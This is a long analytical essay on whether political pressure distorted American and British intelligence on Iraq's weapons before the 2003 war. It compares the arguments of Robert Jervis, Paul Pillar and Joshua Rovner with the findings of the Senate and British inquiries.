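Canadian analysts therefore had much the same information as the Americans, worked under little pressure and did better, as one would expect if pressure mattered. This also casts doubt on Jervis's claim that better analysis would have led to much the same conclusion. Barnes's study appeared a decade after Jervis's book, so he could not have used it, though he did mention signs that Canadian officials were sceptical. Still, Canada is only one case, and its analysts may have differed from the Americans in other ways. Even one person can make a difference. Jervis thought that the American nuclear assessment would have been much less alarming if a different CIA analyst had been the first to examine the aluminium tubes.

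### The refusal to endorse an al-Qaeda link

Jervis's best comparison is with the claim that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, which officials pressed the agencies to support much harder than they pressed the weapons claims. The agencies accepted that senior people on both sides had been in contact. But they consistently said they had no credible evidence that Saddam had a role in the September 11 attacks or was collaborating with Osama bin Laden, and they saw no significant chance that he would give al-Qaeda WMD.

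Officials kept telling the analysts to look again, and the Pentagon set up a unit to find connections. Jami Miscik, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, threatened to resign if the White House did not stop. As Powers wrote in The New York Review of Books, the White House official Stephen Hadley was still trying to make her change the wording of a paper on the subject two months before the invasion. If the agencies had been willing to write whatever officials wanted, they would surely have reported these connections. Jervis asks why anyone should think they gave way on weapons, where officials were already fairly satisfied with the assessments and had less need to push.

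Daniel Nexon, a political scientist at Georgetown University, called this a blunder of "academic logic" in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012). He argued that officials choose their fights and are more likely to threaten to resign over one they think they can win. An agency already fighting the White House over al-Qaeda might also have been more willing to give way on weapons. Nexon shows that such a trade was possible but offers no evidence that anyone at the CIA made one.

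A better reason for caution is Jervis's own observation, later in the book, that analysts are most likely to conform when they are uncertain about their own judgments. Many CIA analysts thought that an alliance with al-Qaeda made no sense for Saddam, so they had a firm basis for resisting pressure to endorse that claim. On weapons, they already agreed with officials about the main point and had only scattered evidence about the details. Their resistance over al-Qaeda shows that they would not endorse a claim they thought was wrong, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would have slightly overstated a claim they thought was probably right.

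The agencies also warned, without being asked by the administration, that the occupation of Iraq was likely to be difficult. Jervis counts this as further resistance to political pressure, but it is weaker evidence because, as he notes elsewhere in the book, these forecasts attracted no public attention, so officials put less pressure on the people who wrote them.

### Which agencies dissented, and when beliefs formed

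If political pressure had distorted the analysis, one might expect the intelligence staff closest to policymakers to have conformed most. State and Defense were the departments most involved in policy, yet the State Department's intelligence bureau was the most sceptical about Iraq's nuclear programme, and Air Force intelligence, part of Defense, dissented on the drones. The CIA, which is supposed to stand apart from policy, took the more alarming view on both.

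Jervis admits that the State Department's dissent can be read another way. Powell had enough standing to protect his analysts, even while he rejected their arguments. Much of the public also equates intelligence with the CIA, so the White House had more reason to press the CIA than any other agency. Powers said more bluntly that what the State and Energy departments think "goes into footnotes and does not matter". If Powers is right, the dissent shows only that nobody bothered to suppress it.

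The Energy Department fits Jervis's pattern only in part, because it dissented on the tubes but still endorsed the majority's conclusion about the nuclear programme. Jervis offers an innocent explanation for the endorsement. From his conversations, he thought the department's analysts may have believed reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, because a technical failure had kept them from receiving a CIA cable that discredited those reports. This would explain the department's vote, but not its analyst's later remark that the department had not wanted to dispute the majority's conclusion before the war.

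Finally, Jervis compares the estimates with earlier ones, since pressure in 2002 cannot have created a belief that people already held in the 1990s. Brookings' *Stretching the Evidence*, an article critical of the Bush administration, accepts that the Clinton administration had also thought Saddam had chemical and biological weapons. The later estimates went further, but Jervis attributes much of the change to new reports. Some of these arrived before there was significant pressure, as the WMD Commission's chronology also shows. He also judges that the Clinton and Bush estimates were closer to each other than either was to the truth.

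This is good evidence that the basic belief did not come from the campaign for war. It explains less well why analysts accepted such weak new reports so readily, and scholars who blame pressure, including Rovner (2012), dispute Jervis's account of the later estimates. Jervis points to one source that may have made senior people more confident for reasons unrelated to pressure. The people drafting the October 2002 estimate, and top officials, were receiving secret reports from a highly placed Iraqi, apparently the foreign minister, Naji Sabri. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, later said that the information had affected his thinking ("You bet it did"). Working analysts did not see these reports, and accounts differ on what Sabri said.

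### Signs of sincere belief

Jervis cites the measures taken to protect soldiers against chemical and biological attack as evidence that analysts and officials believed Iraq had the weapons. He gives more weight to how people throughout the intelligence agencies reacted when searches after the invasion found nothing. They were surprised, even disbelieving, and accepted the truth slowly and grudgingly. David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong, and I certainly include myself here", as quoted in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq*.

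The soldiers' protective suits are evidence that planners had not secretly concluded that Iraq was disarmed, but they do not show that anyone was certain it had weapons. A commander who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a nerve gas attack would still want his soldiers to have the suits.

However, the invasion plan did not assign enough troops to guard the places where the United States expected to find WMD, which is odd if officials feared that terrorists would get hold of the weapons. Jervis attributes this to the small size of the force and poor planning for the period after the war. He adds that General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, seems to have assumed that Iraqis would simply direct his troops to the sites. On that account, Franks was careless about guarding the sites but took it for granted that the weapons existed.

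The analysts' surprise is better evidence, because analysts who knew their claims were false would have expected the searches to fail. Their surprise makes it hard to believe that analysts across the agencies were lying about the existence of the weapons. But it does not rule out motivated bias, because analysts who had talked themselves into a convenient belief would have been just as surprised as those who had reached it by careful reasoning.

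### The Downing Street memo

People who think the Bush administration distorted the intelligence often quote a British memo of 23 July 2002 from Matthew Rycroft to David Manning, two of Blair's aides. It recorded the impressions of Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, who had returned that month from talks in Washington. Dearlove had concluded that Bush wanted to remove Saddam by force and to justify this by "the conjunction of terrorism and WMD". The memo continues: "But the intelligence and the facts were being fixed around the policy."

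Jervis argues that this line refers to the supposed links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, not to Iraq's weapons programmes. British and American intelligence agreed almost completely about the weapons, so Dearlove would have had little reason to complain that pressure was pushing the Americans towards a conclusion his own side thought was justified. The complaint would have made sense if it was about al-Qaeda, because some American officials were claiming a link that the agencies did not accept. Jervis also notes that, according to Tenet, Dearlove later said the memo had misquoted him.

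Jervis's reading is possible, but the wording does not require it. The sentence before the line about fixing the facts mentions both terrorism and WMD, and the line itself is not limited to terrorism. British agreement about the weapons does not settle what Dearlove meant either, because someone can accept a conclusion and still notice that others are selecting the evidence for it.

The memo is weak evidence for the opposite view too. It is one official's record of another's impression, and Dearlove has disputed it. It does not identify who was doing the fixing, and the line could equally describe officials choosing what to cite or analysts changing what they wrote. It was also written more than two months before the agencies finished the October 2002 estimate, so it cannot describe how they completed it.

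### What Jervis concedes

Jervis does criticize how officials used the intelligence. He writes that Bush cited a British report that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa and wrongly implied that American intelligence agreed with it. He accuses officials of cherry-picking and of "stovepiping", or sending selected raw reports straight to policymakers without letting analysts evaluate them. He also criticizes Blair for publicizing a report that Iraq could use chemical weapons within 45 minutes. Blair left the impression that these weapons could strike across the region and omitted that they were short-range battlefield weapons, which would have been useful mainly for defence.

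Jervis treats these distortions as evidence for his case. He argues that if the agencies had given in to political pressure, officials could have reported accurately what the agencies said. This argument is strong for al-Qaeda, where the agencies refused to give officials what they wanted, but weaker for the weapons, because analysts could have moved part of the way towards the officials' position and left the officials to exaggerate the rest.

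Jervis concedes that pressure affected the analysts. It discouraged critical thinking, encouraged too much certainty and made their analysis less nuanced. Analysts and their managers knew that superiors would attack any suggestion that Saddam's capabilities were limited. Cheney's confidence may also have influenced them, since a vice president might have seen secret reports that they had not. A senior military intelligence officer recalled that when Cheney said he was sure, the reaction was "well, who are we to argue?" Jervis thinks pressure had the most effect shortly before the war, when analysts did not reconsider their judgments even though UN inspectors were finding nothing.

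These concessions narrow Jervis's conclusion considerably. He thinks better analysts would still have written that Iraq probably had weapons, and that much of what was wrong with the estimates was their excessive certainty. If political pressure encouraged that certainty, it contributed to one of the main faults he finds. His comparisons give good reason to think that pressure did not create the belief that Iraq had weapons, but they do not show that analysts would have described the evidence so confidently without pressure.

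Jervis thinks Bush would have gone to war anyway, so the difference between "probably has" and "has" may not have mattered much to him. But it could have mattered to Powell, many Democrats and many members of Blair's Labour Party. Jervis writes that only the belief that Iraq's WMD capabilities were growing overcame their reluctance.

### The exchange with Thomas Powers

Powers's review appeared in May 2010, and he and Jervis argued over it in the same magazine in July. Powers complained that Jervis demanded a "strangely high standard for proof" that the White House had meddled. He thought the errors themselves were proof enough, because the White House had wanted a frightening estimate to persuade Congress, and the CIA had produced one that was wrong on every point and always in the direction the White House favoured.

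Jervis's approach suggests the reply that analysts who all assume Iraq is hiding weapons will tend to make mistakes in the same direction, whether or not anyone pressures them. Powers also proposed a rule that the CIA does whatever the president wants, at least on matters the president takes seriously. That rule fails on al-Qaeda, where the CIA resisted for months. Powers granted that Tenet had not always given in and had repeatedly stopped the administration from citing the African uranium report.

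Powers had a better answer to Jervis's claim that politicization came only "late in the day". He wrote that this "is when politicization counts", because the content of the final estimate is what matters. But Jervis mainly meant the months after the agencies had issued the October 2002 estimate, so the two men were partly talking about different periods.

In an August 2010 letter to *The New York Review of Books*, Fulton Armstrong gave the kind of inside account that Jervis had not found. Armstrong was the national intelligence officer for Latin America from 2000 to 2004, and so a member of the council that produced the estimate. He wrote that his colleagues in charge of the Iraq estimate had boasted in closed meetings about dividing the agencies. They said they had finally found an Energy Department employee willing to contradict his department's view of the tubes. They were proudest of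 having confined the State Department's dissent to a footnote on a lesser judgment. When Armstrong later challenged the evidence, one of them bellowed, "Who are you to question this paper?" and said that even *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* agreed with it. The officers later received large cash awards for their work.

Armstrong did not work on Iraq, and he wrote almost eight years after the events without naming the people he accused. Even by his account, they may have been sincere, since someone who defends a paper by shouting that the newspapers agree with it may well believe what it says. But if Armstrong's account is accurate, the officers looked for an employee who would contradict his own department's experts, and were pleased to have pushed a dissent into a footnote. People who do that are not describing the evidence fairly, even if they are convinced that the weapons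 exist.

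## Pillar's and Rovner's case that policy bent the intelligence

Jervis conceded that pressure from officials had made analysts too certain, though he thought they would have reached much the same conclusion without it. Paul Pillar, a CIA veteran, and Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, give that excess certainty much more weight. They argue that officials politicized the intelligence on Iraq without ordering anyone to write something false. Neither thinks analysts reported weapons they did not believe existed.

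### Pillar's testimony

Pillar was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, in charge of coordinating all the agencies' assessments of Iraq, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006). An article he published in *Foreign Affairs* after retiring made him the first senior CIA insider to criticize the use of prewar intelligence under his own name, according to The New York Times' *Ex-C.I.A. Official Says Iraq Data Was Distorted* (2006).

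Pillar's main claim is that officials decided to invade Iraq and then looked for intelligence to support the decision, when normally they would read the intelligence before deciding what to do. Some of his evidence comes from his own experience. In Frontline's *paul pillar*, an interview for an American television series, he said that no policymaker sent him a request about Iraq until about a year into the war. Military planners had asked the agencies for plenty of help, but the October 2002 estimate was the Senate's idea. The White House did ask Pillar's colleagues in May 2002 for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons. That request fits his argument because he thinks the paper was meant to persuade the public rather than advise the president.

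Pillar therefore denies that the estimate caused the war, and in his article he denied that weapons intelligence in general did. A commentator in The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* (2006) called the broader claim explosive and wanted more facts to back it. The claim about the estimate alone is easier to defend. Even Roger George, in *In Defense of Irrelevance*, a critical review of Pillar's 2011 book, accepted that the estimate came too late to affect the White House's decisions of summer 2002. But officials already had years of earlier assessments and the articles in the President's Daily Brief, and the estimate's timing does not show that these had no influence. At an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, Pillar said the main motive for the war was to shake up the politics of the Middle East and encourage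 democracy there. He offered this as his interpretation, not as something he had heard officials say.

He also accuses officials of cherry-picking raw reports, which they could read on their own screens without any analyst's evaluation. Most of his examples concern al-Qaeda. Officials and their allies compiled lists of meetings and phone calls between Iraqis and members of the group, although enough digging could link almost any two people this way. Pillar calls the supposed alliance "a manufactured issue", but says the weapons issue was not manufactured.

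Pillar's main example of cherry-picked weapons intelligence is the report that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, which Bush cited in January 2003. The commentator in The Christian Science Monitor replied that the CIA had cleared Bush's sentence. But that clearance doesn't show that the report was a fair selection. According to Pillar, the agencies had left the report out of their own public paper because they doubted it.

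### How analysts can bend without orders

Pillar, in *The Perils of Politicization*, a chapter from 2010, explains how policy can affect analysis without anyone giving an order. Analysts read newspapers and know what their superiors want to hear. Most of their judgments are about how much or how likely, so he compares an intelligence judgment to a sliding lever, which a slight push can move. In August 1964, for example, analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from ambiguous intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers for a second time. They said yes, as the Johnson administration wanted, and later research suggests that they were wrong.

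An assessment of a weapons programme contains dozens of such judgments, and many people work on it. Managers add to the effect if they question unwelcome drafts harder than welcome ones, because analysts then stop writing the unwelcome ones. Officials also shape the output through the questions they ask, and can then be impressed by the number of papers they get back, much as the WMD Commission found with the President's Daily Brief. According to The Nation, Pillar wrote in his article of "policymaker self-deception", a charge closer to motivated bias than to lying.

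The WMD Commission noticed that managers treated drafts unequally, but Pillar complained that it never asked why. He thought it was obvious that managers wanted to avoid the unpleasantness of putting unwelcome papers on policymakers' desks. He had been a manager himself, so his guess is informed, but he does not name anyone who admitted to this.

Pillar also supports an idea that Nexon raised against Jervis, that the agencies' fight over al-Qaeda weakened their resistance on weapons. He writes that an agency can have only so many disputes with the officials it serves, and that those over terrorism left intelligence officers less willing to raise doubts about the weapons. Unlike Nexon, Pillar can testify from his own experience, but he gives no example of an officer who kept quiet about weapons for this reason.

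Pillar told an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations that he doubted the weapons assessments would have differed fundamentally without politicization, though he expected their wording, emphasis and caveats would have changed. This is close to Jervis's view. Pillar also told Frontline that analysts may have leaned towards warning because they knew a war was coming and did not want chemical weapons to surprise American soldiers. That motive would have pushed analysts towards the same errors even if they had not cared about the White House's approval.

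### How far to trust Pillar

Pillar had a reputation to protect, because he shared responsibility for the October 2002 estimate and worked on the public version. He and his colleagues are less to blame for the war if politics distorted the estimate and the estimate had no effect on the decision to invade. He also says he always thought the war was a mistake. George, who had once worked with him, found the book's tone strident and wrote that Pillar made intelligence look more like a victim of failure than a cause of it.

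George also asked why there had not been more uproar inside the agencies if politicization was as blatant and widespread as Pillar said. This is a good objection to Pillar's stronger language, but a weaker one to his account of small adjustments, which people might make without noticing. That account is very hard to test, however. Pillar admits that few cases of politicization can be proved, because nobody can show what an agency would have written in a different political climate.

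Danielle Pletka of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *It's no secret* that the CIA itself was political and had spent much of its energy before the war trying to prevent Saddam's overthrow. She added that two bipartisan inquiries had found no pressure on analysts. Her theory might explain leaks to newspapers, but an agency trying to prevent the war is unlikely to have produced the October 2002 estimate. The inquiries are also weak evidence for her case, since they relied mainly on asking the analysts.

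Critics also asked why Pillar had waited until he retired. He answered that his job before then had been to produce intelligence and that his new one was to write about public issues. He added that in 2003, while still in government, he had published a new introduction to his book on terrorism, in which he wrote that Powell's UN speech had not shown an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

Pillar is most believable when he admits things that reflect badly on him or weaken his case. He told Frontline that some of the failure to check sources was "outright sloppiness", and that he regretted his part in the public paper, which he came to see as advocacy. He also conceded that the weapons judgments would have been much the same anyway. His opinions about why officials and other managers acted as they did deserve less weight.

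### Rovner's theory of when officials apply pressure

In his dissertation, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008), Rovner starts by asking why a president would risk a scandal by trying to change intelligence he dislikes when he is free to ignore it. The dissertation preceded his book *Fixing the Facts* (2011).

Rovner argues that officials pressure intelligence agencies because they want help winning public arguments. The agencies have secrets that nobody else can check, so their support is unusually persuasive and their open disagreement is unusually damaging. He expects officials to apply pressure when they have both publicly committed themselves to a controversial policy and met opposition from a "critical constituency", meaning a group that could defeat the policy or end their careers. If either condition is missing, they can ignore what the agencies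 write.

Rovner distinguishes direct politicization, in which leaders intervene to change particular conclusions, from indirect politicization, in which they signal which answers they would like. He expects the direct kind when leaders are firmly committed to a policy and face strong opposition. Unlike Pillar, he treats cherry-picking as a form of neglect rather than politicization, because an official who picks out convenient reports does not change the agencies' own conclusions.

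The Vietnam War fits this theory well. In 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson faced little opposition at home, his administration ignored two estimates that undermined the case for fighting. By 1967 the antiwar movement was strong, and CIA analysts were drafting an estimate that put enemy forces at perhaps twice the military's figure. This time the White House pressed the agency to accept the lower number. Rovner also compares the United States with Britain, where ministers work much more closely with intelligence staff. He finds much the same pattern of politicization in both countries, including in the dossier Blair's government published, which is evidence against the idea that closeness causes it.

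### The summer and autumn of 2002

Rovner writes that the Bush administration at first mostly ignored the intelligence agencies' work on Iraq. After the September 11 attacks, officials wanted evidence of a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and when the CIA's answers disappointed them, they set up their own unit in the Pentagon. Rovner finds no sign that they tried to manipulate estimates before the summer of 2002.

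That summer officials began to say there was no doubt about Iraq's weapons and to ask analysts the same questions repeatedly. In July newspapers reported on a detailed war plan, and a Senate committee began hearings on Iraq at the end of the month. In August Brent Scowcroft, who had been national security adviser to Bush's father, argued publicly against an invasion. Cheney's speech to veterans on 26 August committed the administration more firmly to removing Saddam. By then senators were questioning the intelligence itself, so officials had reason to care what the agencies wrote.

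The agencies showed signs of change even on al-Qaeda, where Jervis thought they had held firm. In June the CIA published a paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda whose preface called it "purposefully aggressive in seeking to draw connections". Analysts in the agency's Middle East office complained that it was one-sided. But the paper at least stated its approach, and it acknowledged critical gaps in knowledge.

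*Iraq: Expanding WMD Capabilities Pose Growing Threat*, a paper the CIA gave senior officials on 1 August, stated confidently that Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. According to Rovner, the agency had gathered no additional evidence for this. At around the same time, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts wrote in a classified paper that they had "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was making chemical weapons. Rovner argues that papers for policymakers were becoming firmer while internal ones remained cautious, and Tenet later admitted that the papers for policymakers were less cautious.

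If papers for different audiences differed, that would be good evidence for Rovner, because new reports should have affected both sets. But his example compares different agencies writing about different weapons. Part of his theory also fits the timing poorly. The CIA delivered its paper on the second day of the Senate hearings, so opposition in the Senate can hardly have caused it. The earlier public statements and repeated questions more plausibly influenced it.

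### The white paper and its missing caveats

The CIA published its white paper a week before the Senate voted on the war. The classified version began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The CIA removed phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" from the public version, so that opinions read like facts. It also wrote that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for nuclear use, while "some" thought they were for conventional weapons. A reader would have thought that only a few individuals disagreed, when whole agencies did, including the one with the most nuclear expertise.

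Most members of Congress never read the classified estimate, according to Pillar. Senator John Kerry cited the white paper in explaining his vote for the authorization of force, which the Senate passed 77 to 23. The people who wrote the paper may well have been sincere. Pillar recalled that none of them, himself included, objected to its substance at the time. But they misdescribed the strength of the evidence to readers who could not check it, and their description would have been wrong even if Iraq had turned out to have the weapons.

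Two Democratic senators, Bob Graham and Carl Levin, noticed that the CIA had left out passages suggesting that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States unless the United States invaded Iraq. Tenet released some of them. When newspapers then reported a split between the agencies and the White House, Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, urged Tenet to clarify the matter. Tenet told a reporter that there was no inconsistency, and later regretted giving the impression that he was becoming "a partisan player". At a White House meeting on 21 December, Bush complained that the CIA's presentation of the case would not convince "Joe Public", and Tenet promised to help improve it.

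These are Rovner's two main examples of direct politicization before the war. They are good evidence that officials recruited Tenet, the head of the intelligence agencies, to help sell a policy. But both took place after the agencies had finished the October 2002 estimate, and they concerned what Tenet would say or release in public. They do not show anyone changing an analyst's conclusion, which is Rovner's definition of direct politicization. His explanation of the estimate therefore has to rest on indirect pressure.

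### The stockpile that grew to 500 tons

Rovner's best example is the estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile. In December 2000 the agencies judged that Iraq had up to 100 tons of chemical agents and the ingredients for making them, and no earlier estimate had gone above 100 tons. In October 2002 they wrote that Iraq probably had between 100 and 500 tons of agent, which made the earlier maximum the low end of the new range.

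If both estimates were right, a stockpile of 500 tons would mean that Iraq had added at least 400 tons in less than two years. If Iraq had 20 tons in 2000, which the earlier estimate allowed, it would have had to make or import another 80 tons to reach even the new minimum.

The analysts had no report of quantities like these. They had satellite pictures of suspicious activity, including what looked like decontamination vehicles at a site near al-Musayyib. One sceptic at the State Department's intelligence bureau pointed out that such a vehicle might be a fire safety truck, since ordinary munitions are hazardous too. The pictures also could not show how many tons Iraq had. In a 2011 essay for FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, Rovner stresses that the 500-ton ceiling came from the size of the stockpile before the 1991 war, not from new information.

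Rovner believes that months of pressure had encouraged this readiness to assume the worst. The example shows that new reports cannot explain the number, but it is weaker evidence that pressure explains it. Analysts who wanted to protect soldiers, or who had lost track of how little they knew, might also have chosen 500. Rovner has evidence that officials pressed the CIA over a particular figure in the Vietnam case, but not in this one.

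### Whether new reports explain the changes

Jervis attributes much of the hardening of the estimates to new reports, while Rovner emphasizes pressure that began in the summer of 2002. Readers can use Rovner's own chronology to compare the two explanations for each type of weapon.

On nuclear weapons, Jervis better explains why the CIA changed its mind. The CIA adopted the centrifuge theory in 2001, soon after learning about the tubes, and the first reports about uranium from Niger arrived late that year, all before Rovner says the pressure began. But Rovner better explains the CIA's certainty, since the evidence about the tubes had not improved by August 2002, when the agency wrote about them so confidently to senior officials.

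The chemical weapons estimate supports Rovner's case, because its upper limit came from an old figure and the new pictures were so ambiguous. Jervis can fairly reply that many of the suspicions about renewed production dated from the spring, before the campaign of public statements and repeated questions. Those earlier suspicions help explain why analysts thought Iraq was adding to its stockpile, but not why they felt able to give such large figures.

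On biological weapons, Jervis is clearly right about what started the change, because analysts were already raising their estimates in 2000 because of Curveball's reports. Their estimate of the chance that smallpox was part of Iraq's programme also hardly changed during 2002. It was 40 to 60 percent in December 2001 and 50 percent in October 2002. If officials' wishes had been raising every estimate, this one should have risen too.

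Rovner emphasizes that the October 2002 estimate was the first to state definitively that Iraq had biological weapons. But he also notes that a February 1999 assessment had judged that Iraq had some biological stockpiles, so the belief was not new. The increase in certainty is harder to justify, because analysts had warned in 2001 that their information on smallpox was poor, and an official notice had already identified one of the sources on mobile laboratories as a fabricator. Pressure may have made such warnings easier to overlook, but analysts had trusted Curveball too much since long before the summer of 2002.

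### Why nobody reassessed the estimates in early 2003

By 7 March 2003, more than three months after inspections resumed, neither the UN's inspectors nor the International Atomic Energy Agency had found signs of revived weapons programmes. Rovner writes that American and British agencies still did not seriously reconsider their main assumptions. Jervis agrees that this was a serious failure and calls it the best evidence of politicization.

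The inspectors' failure to find weapons did not prove that Iraq had none. Suppose an analyst was 90 percent sure that Iraq had weapons, and thought the inspectors had an even chance of finding something by March if it did. When they found nothing, her confidence should have fallen to about 82 percent. She could reasonably have still believed that Iraq had weapons, but she should have told her readers that she was less sure and rechecked the reports that had made her confident. The agencies' failure to do this is more suspicious than their failure to change their conclusion.

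Rovner suggests that publishing the estimate had made it harder to revise, because the agencies would have had to admit publicly that they had been wrong. Managers had also seen Tenet side with the White House and resigned themselves to war. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, tried for months to pursue information from the Iraqi foreign minister, Naji Sabri. According to Drumheller, Sabri had said Iraq had no mobile biological factories and would need at least 18 to 24 months to build a crude bomb, even if it obtained the nuclear material abroad. When one of Drumheller's subordinates asked for a meeting about this, someone at headquarters told him, "It's about regime change."

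Drumheller was an angry critic of the administration, and other accounts of what Sabri said differ from his. The lack of a reassessment may also have had nothing to do with pressure. Analysts had been explaining away evidence against the weapons for years and could have done the same with the inspectors' reports. But Pillar told Frontline that one reason people had not checked sources properly was that everyone knew no decision depended on it. If he is right, officials had discouraged a reassessment just by making it obvious that one would change nothing.

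On 11 February 2003, Tenet told Congress that the case against Iraq had "a solid foundation of intelligence". He may well have believed it, but according to Rovner, Tenet's analysts had not re-examined their assumptions since the inspectors returned.

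## Inquiries that found overstatement but made no finding of deceit

Officials could have described the assessments of Iraq's weapons unfairly to the public even if they did nothing to distort the assessments themselves. The US Senate's intelligence committee examined this possibility in its *Report on Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials* (2008). British inquiries led by Lord Hutton, Lord Butler and Sir John Chilcot raised the same issue about Tony Blair's government. The Senate committee, Butler and Chilcot all found claims that went further than the intelligence, but none concluded that anyone had set out to deceive.

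### How the senators compared speeches with intelligence

The senators started with five speeches: Cheney's to veterans, Bush's at the UN and in Cincinnati, his State of the Union address of January 2003, and Powell's to the Security Council. They added other statements senior officials made between the summer of 2002 and the invasion.

The senators sorted the claims by subject, with up to 20 in a section, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*. They then compared the claims with what Crail describes as "hundreds" of finished intelligence documents from before 19 March 2003. They also described what searchers found after the invasion but did not base their conclusions on it.

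The senators reached 16 conclusions. The main ones were:

| Subject | Grade | What the senators added |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | "generally substantiated" | Officials did not convey the substantial disagreements among the agencies |
| Biological weapons | "substantiated" | The grade also covers claims about production and mobile laboratories |
| Chemical weapons | "substantiated" | Before the October 2002 estimate, Bush and Cheney did not reflect the agencies' uncertainty about whether Iraq was producing any |
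| Possession of WMD in general | "generally substantiated" | Before late 2002, many statements about continuing production were more certain than the intelligence |
| Underground WMD facilities safe from airstrikes | "not substantiated" | This was a claim by Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense |
| Iraq's contacts with al-Qaeda | "substantiated" | Officials left the impression that the contacts had led to substantive cooperation |
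| A partnership with al-Qaeda, or weapons training for it | "not substantiated" | The agencies dismissed the idea of a partnership and doubted the main source on training |
| Saddam's willingness to arm terrorists against the United States | "contradicted" | The agencies judged him unwilling to carry out such attacks at that time |
| Postwar prospects | "did not reflect the concerns and uncertainties" | There were few assessments before January 2003, and senior officials had not asked for them |

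### The weapons claims

Bush's statement in September 2002 that Iraq "possesses biological and chemical weapons" was false, but it largely matched what the intelligence agencies were writing. Officials who made such claims were repeating the analysts' mistake.

The nuclear claims are harder to excuse. On 8 September 2002, Cheney said on television that "we do know, with absolute certainty" that Saddam was trying to acquire equipment to enrich uranium. That day Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, described the aluminium tubes as "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes. The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Senate Intelligence Committee Report Confirms Bush Administration Spun the Truth* (2008) contrasts both remarks with the dissent of Energy Department experts, who had thought since 2001 that the tubes were for rockets.

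"Generally substantiated" is a generous grade for those two remarks. The senators graded each subject as a whole, so Cheney's "absolute certainty" received the same grade as milder statements that most of the agencies would have accepted. An earlier study, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2004), assessed officials' statements one by one. Its compilers called only ten statements "simply false". They judged most of the statements in their database misleading because the speakers had expressed certainty where there was none or had left out intelligence officials' doubts.

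The senators rated the biological claims more favorably, although those about mobile laboratories rested almost entirely on the engineer codenamed Curveball. The rating is fair to officials, because analysts had told them that several sources supported the claims. But it is not evidence that the claims were well founded, because the senators were comparing officials' statements with those of analysts, and any exaggeration by an analyst would have counted as support.

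Under this method, the verdict on claims about chemical weapons also depended on when officials made them. The senators faulted Bush and Cheney for what they said about production before the October 2002 estimate, when analysts were still unsure whether Iraq was producing chemical weapons. In the estimate, analysts wrote that it was, so officials who made the same claim afterwards were in line with the intelligence. Their claims that winter passed the test largely because the analysts had become more confident, although the evidence had barely improved.

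John Prados, a historian at the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, thought this made the test unsound. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados (2008) argued that the administration had solicited the intelligence that later "substantiated" its claims. His main evidence is a July 2002 draft of the CIA's public white paper, written two months before the Senate asked for the estimate that the paper supposedly summarized. He found that every change between the draft and the published version strengthened the charges against Iraq, and that the changes closely followed comments from a Pentagon policy office.

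The draft is good evidence that the CIA was preparing a public case against Iraq before anyone had asked for a full assessment. It is weaker evidence that officials dictated the classified estimate, and it doesn't explain the biological claims, which analysts had begun to strengthen in 2000. But Prados is right that "substantiated" means less if the speakers had influenced the documents used to check their claims.

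Crail notes that the senators also did not compare officials' statements with the findings of the UN inspectors, who carried out more than 760 inspections at about 500 sites between November 2002 and February 2003. By mid-February the inspectors had reported no evidence of active chemical or biological programmes. An official who claimed in March 2003 to be certain about the weapons could therefore pass the senators' test by agreeing with an estimate that analysts had written before the inspections began.

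Rumsfeld's claim failed even this lenient test. He told the House Armed Services Committee in 2002 that a good many of the facilities "we do know" were "underground and deeply buried". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*, Senator Ron Wyden replied that many analysts suspected such places existed, but no agency claimed to know where they were or even to be certain they existed. Wyden thought Rumsfeld wanted to make airstrikes look inadequate and so strengthen the case for a ground invasion. Comparing the claim with the intelligence supports Wyden's first point, but his view of the motive is a guess.

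### Al-Qaeda and the arming of terrorists

Officials departed furthest from the intelligence when they spoke about terrorism. Their statements about contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda were true, but the senators found that these statements left the impression that the two were cooperating, which the agencies did not believe. Whether this was spinning or lying depends on whether the speaker knew the impression was false.

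For example, Cheney said in a television interview on 8 September 2002 that he was not alleging Iraqi responsibility for the September 11 attacks, but then said of Mohamed Atta, one of the hijackers, that "we have reporting that places him in Prague with a senior Iraqi intelligence official". The report existed, but the agencies never confirmed the meeting, and Cheney's listeners could not have known how weak the report was. According to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward that the Senate Democratic Caucus quoted, Powell did not believe in the link and refused to put it in his UN speech.

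Powell was less careful when he claimed, as Bush also did, that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. Gertz (2008), in *CNN, Fox News falsely suggested Senate report finding Bush administration "misled Americans"*, reprinted the committee's conclusion that the Defense Intelligence Agency had regularly questioned the main source's credibility, as the CIA did later.

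The senators used the word "contradicted" only about Saddam's readiness to give WMD to terrorists for attacks on the United States. Bush warned in his January 2003 State of the Union address that Saddam could do this "secretly, and without fingerprints". The agencies had written in their October 2002 estimate that Saddam was then unwilling to attack the United States, partly because an attack would strengthen the American case for war. Most of their assessments suggested that he would be more likely to start hostilities if he thought an invasion was imminent.

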